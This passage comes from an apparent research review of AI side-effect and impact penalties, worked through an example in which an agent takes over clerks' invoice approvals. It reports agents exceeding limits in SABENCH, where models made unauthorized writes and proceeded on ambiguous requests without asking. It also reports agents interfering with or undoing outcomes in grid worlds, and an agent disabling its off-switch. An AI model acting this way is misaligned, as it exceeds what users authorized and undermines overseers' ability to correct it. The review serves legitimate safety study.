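Armstrong and Levinstein reasoned that people can describe the benefit they want much more clearly than the harms they fear, so designers can exempt that specific benefit from the impact penalty.

In their simplest version, the loophole is for a message O that the AI sends. Their penalty compares the world if the AI turns on, an event they call X, with the world if it does not, ¬X. With the exemption added, the penalty is

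R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

where V stands for the values of all the measured quantities, and the maximum is over every combination of values they could take. Both probabilities assume that the same message went out. To make this possible without the AI, the designers set up another system that produces a random message, which has a tiny chance of matching.

Let O be the agent's decisions on the invoices. In the comparison world, the random system happens to produce the same decisions, and we assume the firm acts on them in the same way. The clerks have nothing to approve in either world, so their skill fades in both and the difference is zero. If the agent also deleted the clerks' manual, the penalty would still apply, because the decisions do not cause the deletion. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the method only blocks other routes of influence, and that the message itself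 can still be very dangerous.

They also suggest conditioning on an announcement of success. Suppose an AI gives investment advice, and its owners will announce in a year that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty then compares worlds in which they make that announcement, with and without the AI. The AI can make them rich, but the result should resemble a world in which they got rich by luck. The announcement should not be too improbable without the AI. In one version, the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, so a random choice would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best.

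How much this exempts depends on the wording of the announcement. Suppose that the only measured quantity is whether anyone at the firm can still approve invoices by hand after a year, and take these invented probabilities:

| Announcement | Ability survives without the agent | Ability survives with the agent | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clerks are off invoices and suppliers are being paid" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
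| "Suppliers are being paid" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the firm announces that the clerks no longer handle invoices, then something else has replaced them in the comparison world too, and they are probably just as out of practice there. If it announces only that suppliers are being paid, the clerks are usually still paying them in the comparison world, so the penalty includes their loss of skill. If the measured quantities also included who approves the invoices, the penalty would include the clerks' loss of that role, even where the firm had asked for it.

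### Asking which features may change

The agent could also ask the user what it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* divides the features of the agent's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it does not know about. The agent treats the unknown ones as forbidden until the user gives permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The goal implies that the robot may change the switch and its own position, but not that it may dirty the carpet on the quickest route or move boxes that might hold something fragile.

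The robot works out which routes would be best under different sets of permissions, and does not ask about any feature that none of those routes would change. In the example, this excludes one door and one box.

If the firm says "replace the clerks", the agent may change who approves the invoices. The request does not permit it to let the clerks' skill fade, so it has to arrange the practice mornings or ask the firm. The failure test gives this result without requiring the designer to settle in advance what the request covers.

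When the agent can ask only a limited number of questions, Zhang and colleagues make it choose the query with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a different one. Suppose it can ask about only one feature. Permission to let the skill fade would gain it 3 points, because it could skip the practice mornings, and permission to discard the manual would gain it 1 point. It could miss a gain of 3 points if it asks about the manual but only 1 if it asks about the skill, so it asks about the skill. This choice depends on how much each permission would help with the task, regardless of what the firm cares about. The agent still keeps the manual, because it keeps whatever it has no permission to change.

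In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh also consider an agent that knows of no safe plan. The goal is for the agent to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If the firm could spare nobody for practice, such an agent could not begin the full handover until somebody had agreed to the loss of skill.

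The method works only for features that the agent represents. A designer who lists files, accounts and payment records may not think to include three people's skills. Permission can also be too broad. Once the firm allows the skill to fade, the agent has no reason to make sure that even one clerk stays practised. Zhang and colleagues mention that a user could allow limited changes, such as moving a box a short distance, but they mostly set this aside for simplicity.

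### Authorized actions

For agents that work from written instructions, a tester can list the exact actions that each instruction permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as

CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where W is the set of changes, or "writes", that the agent successfully made, A_explicit is the set that the user authorized, and the backslash means "except those in". A_implicit covers only minor bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a linked support ticket, which counts as collateral damage because nobody asked for it.

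The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized write in 15.2%. Of the successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized write. The rate of unauthorized writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was about 21% or 22% on tasks that involved linked items or several tools, and about 9% to 11% on other tasks.

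The models made unauthorized writes most often when requests were ambiguous. In 45 of the tasks, the instruction matched more than one target, such as two emails with the same subject. The models had been instructed to ask before changing anything in such cases, so the authorized set was empty. They went ahead without asking in 38.8% of those runs. On the other tasks, they made unauthorized writes in 8.4% of all runs and 4.1% of successful runs.

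Three of the models ran a subset of 115 tasks with a stricter instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. The instruction cut collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

People do not always agree on what an instruction authorizes, either. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority matched the benchmark on 72 of those.

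An agent told to "get the invoices approved" similarly may not know whether it is allowed to make the clerks' decisions itself. If it guesses, it may end the clerks' role when nobody asked it to. SABENCH does not show how often this would happen, because its ambiguities are mostly about which item the user meant, not whose work the agent may take over.

Suppose, though, that the firm authorizes the whole handover, including the agent's approval of every invoice and the removal of the clerks' access to the payment system. If the agent makes only those changes, then every member of W is also in A_explicit, and

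CD = W \ A_explicit = ∅

The agent has caused no collateral damage by this definition, even if the clerks forget the work and the firm can no longer check its payments. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that it measures compliance with authorization, not the resulting harm. Measuring compliance makes the results easy to audit, but a penalty based on the same formula would exempt every consequence of an authorized action.

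If the firm had authorized only the approvals, removing the clerks' access would count as collateral damage, so the narrower authorization would protect their role. The gradual loss of their skill would still not count, because the agent does not write that change to any system.

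## What each baseline records when a role is handed over

An exemption deliberately removes the clerks' loss of skill from the penalty. The loss can also be left out by accident, because a penalty counts only differences from the baseline, and the clerks may no longer know the work in the baseline either. That depends on which baseline the designer chose and who took the clerks off the invoices.

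### Two ways to hand over the invoices

Suppose each time step is a month. In Case A, the firm switches the agent on while the clerks are still at work, and the agent takes them off the queue in month 1. Their skill lapses in month 5, and the firm then loses the two future tasks that depend on it. In Case B, the firm reassigns the clerks itself and switches the agent on the next day. Their skill again lapses in month 5. Assume for now that in Case B the firm would leave the clerks in their new posts even if the agent did nothing.

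| Baseline | What the present is compared with | Case A: the agent moves the clerks | Case B: the firm moves them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The day of the switch-on | 0.2 every month from month 5 | 0.2 every month from month 5, even if the agent is idle |
| Inaction | A history in which the agent never acted | 0.2 every month from month 5 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | The same history without the agent's last action | 0 | 0 |
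| Stepwise, with rollouts | The same, continued into the future | About 0.2, once, in month 1 | 0 |

All three clerks could still approve invoices on the day of the switch-on, even in Case B, where they had left the queue only a day earlier. The starting-state baseline therefore records the loss of their skill in both cases. If the firm had moved them a year earlier, they would already have lost the skill, and this baseline would record no loss either.

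The inaction baseline depends on what the clerks would be doing if the agent did nothing. In Case A they would still be approving invoices in month 5, so ten future tasks are possible in the baseline and eight in reality. In Case B they would be in their new posts whatever the agent did, so their skill lapses in the baseline too. A firm could therefore avoid the penalty by moving the clerks one day before switching the agent on, instead of leaving the move to the agent.

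Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses the loss in Case A. In month 1 the clerks know the work whether or not the agent has just taken the queue, so there is no difference yet. By month 5 the clerks have forgotten the work, but the baseline contains everything the agent did before its last action, including taking the queue, so they have forgotten it in the baseline too.

With rollouts, the penalty calculation compares two simulated futures in month 1. In one, the agent takes the queue and then does nothing more. In the other, it does nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues score each future with a weighted average over all its steps:

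RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k more months of inaction, V(sₖ) in this example is the share of future tasks possible in that state, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later months count less. The two futures match in months 1 to 4 and differ by 0.2 from month 5 on, so the deviation is 0.2 × γ⁴, or about 0.19 if γ is 0.99. At a penalty weight of 100, the agent incurs a penalty of about 19 in month 1 and nothing afterwards.

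Slow losses count for less under this formula. If the skill took 100 months to lapse, the deviation would be only 0.07. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two futures at a single later step. The planning agents in their tests simulated inaction only as far as the ninth step, so a skill that lapsed in the tenth month would not be counted.

Rollouts also matter when the agent sets up something else to do the clerks' work. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post on an online forum, considers an agent that builds a second agent and then does nothing. Because the first agent's last action is always inaction, the present state matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero, whatever the second agent does. An invoice agent could similarly write an automatic approval rule and do nothing while the rule empties the clerks' queue. According to a comment under the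 post, rollouts would detect this, since the second agent's effects appear in only one of the two futures. The penalty then applies to the act of creating the second agent.

### Where the comparison branches off

The starting-state baseline is a snapshot, while each of the others follows actual events up to some point and then branches into a history in which something didn't happen. The penalty includes less of the handover when the branch comes later.

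If the baseline branches off at the agent's last action, the comparison covers only that action. If it branches off when the agent is switched on, the comparison covers everything the agent has done since. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the AI never turned on, also brings in the effects of its presence, such as a firm reassigning its staff on the day it installs the software. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* formalizes this distinction with a rule for how the world develops when nobody deploys the agent, separate from the rules for each action a deployed agent can take.

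A world in which the agent never started is hard to define, however. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, people would probably try again, so the comparison world would get its agent a day late. The clerks would lose the queue there too. By month 6 their skill would have lapsed in both worlds, and even Case A would show almost no lasting difference. The same would happen if the firm bought a rival system instead. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to ignore later attempts to switch it on, but they don't give details.

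People's reactions can also shift the result in the opposite direction. Case B assumed that the firm would leave the clerks in their new posts even if the agent did nothing. But a firm with an idle agent and unpaid suppliers would probably call the clerks back within weeks. The inaction baseline would then contain three practised clerks and record a deviation of 0.2 after all. So its result in Case B depends on a forecast of what managers would have done if the agent had done nothing.

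Turner and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the agent's surroundings come to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the surroundings are already well arranged when the agent starts. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way keep them that way. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging them in response to the agent. The clerks' skill fits the inaction baseline best, because it lasts only while the weekly work maintains it. The stepwise baseline suits a firm that notices the loss of skill and responds.

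A baseline can record the loss in Case B without this kind of forecast only if it branches off before the firm decides to delegate. The agent then receives a penalty for the firm's choice. At a weight of 100, it loses 20 points a month from month 5, whether it works or stays idle. The penalty is the same however the agent approves invoices, so it cannot affect how the agent does that work. The agent can avoid the penalty only by restoring the clerks' skill, so the penalty rewards it for reversing the firm's decision.

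A comparison that branches off this early is better suited to judging the decision itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses its baseline for a similar purpose. That baseline is how well things would go, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. If the firm could have had the agent before it moved the clerks, the comparison might well include their loss and count it against the decision to deploy, which is where the responsibility lies.

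### Interference

The sushi restaurant from the earlier example of interference is one of the small grid worlds in which Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, so only the penalty gives it a reason to prefer one route.

Under the starting-state baseline, the clerks in Case B are in the same position as the sushi. Their skill is going to lapse because of something the firm did, and the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing that. In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has nothing to gain except from the side-effects term. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy π then does better than the baseline policy π′, which here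 means doing nothing:

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

W is the total value of the side-effects term over time, and s₀ is the state at the start. In Case B an idle agent loses 20 points every month from month 5, while an agent that keeps the clerks in practice loses none. The starting-state baseline therefore creates an incentive to interfere. An agent the firm bought to sort the post would have the same incentive, even though its job had nothing to do with invoices.

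The interference may be harmless. The agent might arrange practice mornings, which the firm may welcome. But it might also delay the clerks' transfer papers, or keep sending them difficult invoices that it could handle itself. The penalty is the same in each case, as long as the clerks stay in practice.

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing receives no penalty, and no policy can do better. Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their future-task reward in worlds without chance events. Such an agent will not resist the firm's decision to move the clerks, but it also has no reason to help them.

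### Undoing the handover

The inaction baseline creates a different incentive: the agent is rewarded for offsetting its own effects, as when it puts the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Offsetting is useful in the open front door example, though.

Krakovna and colleagues show that an agent with a stepwise baseline and rollouts would leave the door open, for the same reason that the car in the earlier example runs the red light. When the agent opens the door, it immediately incurs the penalty for whatever the wind will break, and closing the door would take an extra step without reducing that penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door because the comparison is still with a house whose door was never opened. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task.

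An agent that takes over the clerks' queue could offset the effects in both ways. It could keep the clerks practised at the work, which is like closing the door because the firm still gets what it asked for. Or it could give the queue back to them after collecting the reward, which undoes the handover, like putting the vase back on the belt.

Suppose that the agent takes over the queue in month 1, as in Case A, and that the penalty counts only losses, at a weight of 100. From month 2 the agent can hold practice mornings, which cost it 3 points over the year and which it has to prepare itself each time. It can also return the queue in month 2 at no cost. Its totals over the first year are as follows:

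| What the agent does after month 1 | Inaction, a single reward of 50 | Inaction, 50 every month | Stepwise with rollouts, a single reward of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the queue and lets the skill lapse | −110 | 440 | 31 |
| Keeps the queue and holds practice mornings | 47 | 597 | 28 |
| Gives the queue back | 50 | 50 | 31 |

Under the inaction baseline with a single reward, the agent loses 20 points a month for eight months if it lets the skill lapse. Practice mornings prevent that loss, but giving the queue back scores 3 points higher, so the agent undoes the job it was asked to do. If the skill had already lapsed, retraining would also be worthwhile, because a course that lowered the agent's score by 12 points would make up the loss within a month.

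If the firm rewards the agent every month, the agent loses 550 points of reward by giving the queue back. It therefore keeps the work and makes sure the clerks stay in practice. Vika suggested this continuing reward. It suits invoices better than vases, because invoices arrive every month and the firm can easily reward the agent for each batch. Lindner and colleagues' objections to such rewards still apply.

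Under the stepwise baseline, the agent already incurred the penalty in month 1. Holding practice mornings would lose the agent 3 points without reducing the penalty, so it doesn't hold them. It also gains nothing by returning the queue. In the earlier version of the example, the agent arranged the practice only because that version treated the whole handover as one event.

The order of events affects the penalty. If the agent could book the practice mornings before taking the queue, and they then ran without its help, both simulated futures would contain practised clerks and there would be no penalty. If the agent has to prepare each session itself, the rollout omits the sessions because the agent takes no further action in it. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump on the assumption that the jumper may do nothing to prepare for the landing. They suggest simulating what the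 agent intends to do next. The future with the handover would then include the planned practice mornings, and the agent would have a reason to plan them.

Naiff and Goel point out that offsetting an old change may hurt people who have since made decisions that depend on it. Three years after the handover, the clerks may have built careers in other departments. The inaction baseline is still a firm where they never left the queue, so the agent still gains by calling them back for retraining.

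Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing over that period. The agent then has a reason to offset recent effects but not old ones. For the clerks, a six-month period would include the lapse in month 5, but a three-month period would not.

### Resetting the baseline

Where a continuing reward isn't practical, Vika proposes restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. In the vase example, the agent earns its reward when the vase leaves the belt. The baseline restarts at that moment, with the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

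The same change also removes the penalty for displacing the clerks. If the agent earns its reward in month 1 for taking over the queue, the new baseline begins in a firm whose clerks have already stopped approving invoices. Their skill lapses in month 5 both in the baseline and in reality, so the deviation is zero. Vika would add rollouts at each reset to penalize delayed effects, so the agent would still incur the penalty of about 19 once. After that, the baseline also lacks practised clerks, and the agent has no reason to retrain anyone.

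The timing of the first reward therefore matters. If the firm first rewarded the agent in month 6, after the new system had been shown to work, the original baseline would apply until then. The agent would lose 40 points in months 5 and 6 by letting the skill lapse, and would do better to give up 3 points to practise. If the agent instead earned a small reward for every invoice, the baseline would restart often enough to behave much like the stepwise one. Vika's proposal assumes that rewards are rare, but a firm would naturally reward invoice approvals more often.

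### What the experiments found

In a 2018 paper, later revised, Krakovna and colleagues used grid worlds to compare the three baselines. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability considers only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach every state from the current state and from the baseline state, and attainable utility compares how well it could do on a set of possible rewards from each. Some versions counted only losses, and others counted every change. In the discounted versions, a state that takes longer to reach counts as partly lost.

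| World and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase: undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability, losses only | Saves the vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase |
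| Vase: discounted unreachability; discounted relative reachability, losses only | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Vase: attainable utility, losses only | Saves the vase | Sometimes puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Vase: relative reachability or attainable utility, all changes | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |

The scores are averages over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties lowered the sushi score to 0, so they caused a failure that the agent with no penalty mostly avoided.

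With the unreachability measure and the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone only because the penalty was at its maximum on every route, as in the box test. A measure like that would neither make an agent interfere with the firm's staffing nor protect the clerks.

The undiscounted versions that saved the vase under the inaction baseline have a similar weakness. They count only permanent losses, and lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to offset. But most skills can also be recovered given enough time, so an undiscounted measure would record no loss if the firm could eventually retrain the clerks or hire others. The invoice example records 0.2 because the two future tasks come at short notice, when nobody has time to learn the work.

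Turner and colleagues reached similar results in a separate 2019 comparison. In one of their worlds, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should not stop it. In another, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase. Their attainable utility agent interfered with the pallet under the starting-state baseline, put the vase back under the inaction baseline, and did neither under the stepwise baseline.

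In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the sushi world to test their reward for future tasks. The exact version of the agent interfered once per episode without a baseline, but never with an inaction baseline running from the start. In a version that estimated the values with a neural network, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

These experiments show that the incentives exist, but they give little evidence of how well a baseline would work in a firm. In the 2018 tests, the agent had a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. The 2020 agents estimated this from experience, in a world where doing nothing has simple effects. Nobody has a comparable model of what three clerks and their manager would have done.

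Later work offers few new comparisons. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, where a single automatically learned auxiliary reward was enough to discourage side effects. The method neither assumes nor models another agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids choosing a baseline by checking each action against a list of authorized actions.

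Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose the stepwise baseline based on the earlier arguments and did not test other baselines. Their grid worlds could not have revealed much interference, because nothing in them changes unless the agent acts. The agent has to reach a goal, and large vats stand in the way, some with a person trapped inside. Smashing a vat is irreversible but frees anyone inside.

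In one world, a vat with a person inside stood on the shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to save time, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty for losses relative to the stepwise baseline, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The person is trapped in the baseline too, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving them there but is penalized for breaking the vat. The rate rose to 99.8% once they added a separate reward for improving other people's situation.

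The clerks in Case B are in a similar position. The firm has already moved them by the time the agent starts, so an agent that lets their skill lapse incurs no penalty under the inaction and stepwise baselines. To make the agent help them, the designer would have to reward that help directly.

### After the handover

Once the agent has the queue, nobody approves invoices if it does nothing. The same problem arises when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline especially unsuitable there, because at every moment it compares the agent's driving with what would happen if nobody steered the car.

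The inaction baseline avoids the problem in Case A, because the clerks would still be handling the invoices if the agent had never acted. In Case B the firm has already removed the clerks, so if the agent does nothing, suppliers go unpaid from the first day unless the firm calls the clerks back. The problem arises in both cases under the stepwise baseline as soon as the agent takes over the queue.

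A bad default can hide other damage. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would end in a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, suppose suppliers stop delivering after a month without payment, which makes three of the firm's future tasks impossible. If the agent carelessly deletes records needed for one of those tasks, the task is lost in both simulated futures, and the penalty barely changes.

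Ordinary work can also count as a deviation from the baseline. A comment under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that a stepwise baseline with rollouts may repeatedly penalize a driver for turning the wheel to stay on the road. If the measure counts all changes, the agent is likewise penalized for approving each month's invoices, because that postpones the day when suppliers stop delivering. Under the inaction baseline in Case A, the clerks would have paid the suppliers, so the agent's approvals change nothing.

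The stepwise baseline can also penalize the agent for giving the role back. Suppose the firm changes its mind in the second year and tells the agent to retrain the clerks and return the queue. The default is now a firm with eight possible future tasks, and retraining raises the number to ten. A measure that counts only losses records no impact, but one that counts all changes records 0.2, which at a weight of 100 gives a penalty of about 20. The agent will then follow the instruction only if doing so is worth more than the penalty.

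Designers have a reason to count all changes, though. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent about to be shut down can achieve more if it prevents the shutdown, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this gain. In their tests, the attainable utility agent that counted only losses disabled its off-switch, while the one that counted every change left it alone. A designer who follows their advice and counts every change makes the agent easier to correct, but also makes it reluctant to return the clerks' work.

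The choice of baseline can remove this conflict only in Case A, where the inaction baseline still contains practised clerks. Returning the role then brings the firm closer to that baseline and lowers the penalty under either kind of measure. In Case B the clerks have lost their skill in the baseline too, so a measure that counts all changes penalizes the agent for restoring that skill.

Designers could instead use a more sensible default than inaction. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but they say such a default is hard to define in general. In a comment under Vika's post, TurnTrout suggests training a simpler policy to use in place of inaction. For the invoices, this might be a basic program that pays routine bills. Suppliers would then get paid in the baseline, but the clerks would have no work there either, so the penalty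 would not record their loss.

Another default is to send the queue back to the clerks. In months 1 to 3 of Case A, the agent could keep the queue for one more month and then return it without any loss of skill, so the deviation would be zero. Month 4 is the last chance to return it before the skill lapses. If the agent keeps the queue then, the firm loses two future tasks that it would have kept under the default, and the penalty is 0.2. The agent therefore incurs the penalty when the handover becomes hard to reverse.

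This default would also record the loss in Case B, but only by treating the firm's reassignment of the clerks as a decision the agent should normally overrule. In both cases, the default is safe only while the clerks are in practice. From month 5 on, it would send invoices to people who can no longer tell which ones are sound.

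## Whose options the penalty counts

Whatever the baseline, a penalty can reflect the clerks' loss only if the deviation measure includes what the clerks can do. The invoice example so far uses such a measure, but the best-known measures include only what the agent can do.

### Three formulas

Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

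R(x; y) = max_π E[γᵣ^N]

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γᵣ is below 1 in the discounted versions and exactly 1 in the undiscounted ones, where only the chance of ever getting there matters. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

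d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Attainable utility uses a set ℛ of other reward functions in place of the states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|ℛ|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

Here Vᵣ(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s by pursuing reward r. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

The future-tasks method adds a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty. In the simplest version, Krakovna and colleagues set the bonus at

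β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. With a baseline state s′, the exponent becomes the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), so the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would be by default. In worlds without chance events, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

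All three formulas assume that the agent does the acting, which follows from their purpose. Krakovna and colleagues want to avoid side effects because people may later give the agent other tasks in the same place. Turner and colleagues expect designers to correct a faulty reward, and they want the agent to remain able to pursue the corrected one. In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues objected that such measures consider only the agent's own future abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures these measures protect as the agent's own options.

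### The clerks as a means

Suppose one of the firm's future tasks is "the disputed batch is approved". The agent can approve the batch, so the task is as reachable after the handover as before, and the loss is zero. The formulas use the agent's best course of action, starting from a state in which the agent is working. A week in which its system fails therefore affects the loss only if the designer has included such failures in the model.

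If the task is instead "a clerk approves the disputed batch", the agent can retrain a clerk, so undiscounted reachability again shows no loss, and discounted reachability falls only because of the delay. If retraining takes three months and γᵣ is 0.99 a month, reachability falls from 1 to 0.99³, or about 0.97. With two such tasks out of ten, the deviation is about 0.006 instead of 0.2, and the penalty at a weight of 100 is about 0.6 instead of 20. The practice mornings, which reduce the task reward by 3, would be worthwhile only at a weight above about 505, compared with 15 before.

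Even if a deadline leaves no time for retraining and the task is lost, the penalty counts the clerks only as a means for the agent to reach a state. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain reachable entirely because of what others do. A person can therefore lose all influence over an outcome while it stays just as reachable.

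### When the agent gains

Attainable utility may register the handover for a different reason: the agent can do more afterwards. Suppose the firm offers the agent access to the payment system this month or never. The designer has chosen three auxiliary rewards: paying suppliers early, keeping cash in the bank and keeping tidy records. The agent could earn 4, 6 and 5 on them without access, and 6, 7 and 5 with it. The total change is 3, which Turner and colleagues divide by 15, the total the agent could earn by doing nothing. The result is 0.2, so at a weight of 100 the penalty is again 20.

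That penalty does not depend on what happens to the clerks. If they kept their access and continued approving invoices alongside the agent, the penalty would still be 20. If the agent arranged for an outside bookkeeping company to take the queue, the clerks would lose their role, but the penalty would be zero because the agent would gain nothing. Practice mornings would not affect the penalty either, so the agent would not hold them.

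The measure does capture authority passing to the agent, but even that depends on the offer being temporary. If the agent could just as easily accept next month, the access would be among its options in both states, and the penalty would shrink to the value of a month's delay.

In the discussion under Vika's 2020 post, Turner defended this focus on the agent. He sees two purposes for impact measures. The more important, in his view, is to stop powerful systems from seeking power catastrophically, and the other is to prevent ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He thinks designers should not need to count other agents' power directly. In the minimal workable design, the AI does not gain much power for itself.

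Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, disagreed. He thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals interact, so he wanted models with at least two players. He added that even if the AI needs no such model, its designers may need one to compare how much power each party has. His work on correcting AI systems had required him to define a safety property about control that did not appear in the agent's reward function.

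Turner's approach would restrain an agent that used successive handovers to gain control of a firm. It would not prevent three people from forgetting how to check an invoice, because the agent gains nothing when they forget. Turner accepted a limit of this kind for ordinary side effects. Some are too distant from the agent to change its options, such as his example of vases breaking on the other side of the planet. He wrote that preventing those would require "semantic structure", meaning information about what things in the world are and which of them people value.

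### What the state leaves out

A designer has to describe the world to the agent as a list of features, such as the number of unpaid invoices or the bank balance. If two situations match on every feature, the agent treats them as the same state, and the deviation between them is zero under any baseline. The penalty therefore cannot count a change in a role, an authority or a skill that is not on the list.

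The omission also distorts the agent's forecasts. If the state does not record whether the clerks have kept up their skills, the agent has to predict the same result whether the queue is returned to them after a month or after fifteen years. It may then judge the handover easily reversible when it is not.

Once the designer adds the feature, how much it counts depends on how finely the designer divides up the world. Suppose the feature is "somebody can approve invoices by hand", which is either true or false, and the agent cannot restore the ability once it is lost. If every combination of features was reachable before, losing the ability makes half of them unreachable, and undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.5. A permanent stain on the office carpet, entered in the same way, also gives 0.5. If the designer instead lists the three clerks' skills separately, losing all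 three leaves only one combination in eight reachable, so the deviation is 7/8.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. In the 2020 discussion, Vika added that an agent might learn some of what matters by observing how people have arranged their surroundings. Either method could give the clerks' skill more weight than the carpet if the feedback or the surroundings show that someone values the skill. A firm that has just asked for the handover may give little sign that it does.

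### Caring coefficients

*Be Considerate* replaces the agent's own prospects with those of others who will use the same surroundings. While the agent is working, it receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function, which gives the total future reward somebody can expect from a given state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right function, since the agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. The simplest future-tasks bonus is a special case with no discounting, where every V belongs to the agent.

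Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. Each step reduced an agent's reward by 1. In the version where both acted at once, the first agent learned while the second followed fixed rules:

| α₂ (with α₁ = 1) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
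| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting loses the first agent 8 more points and saves the second 8, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1. A very small coefficient therefore secured most of the benefit, and raising it above 1 only shifted a loss from the second agent to the first.

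A coefficient can also apply to one individual. In another example, someone lost 20 points whenever anybody walked through her garden. The agent took the short path through the garden when her coefficient was 0 and walked around it when her coefficient was 1. At 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third party to take the longer route too.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, present the same approach as a way to respect people with differing values. One version counts skills directly. It uses "options", a technical term for courses of action that someone can start only in certain states. The final reward is

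α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · 1_I(s′)

where I is the set of states in which somebody could start a particular option, and 1_I(s′) is 1 if s′ is one of those states and 0 if not. When all the options are equally likely, the added reward is proportional to how many of them people could still start.

### The clerks' coefficient

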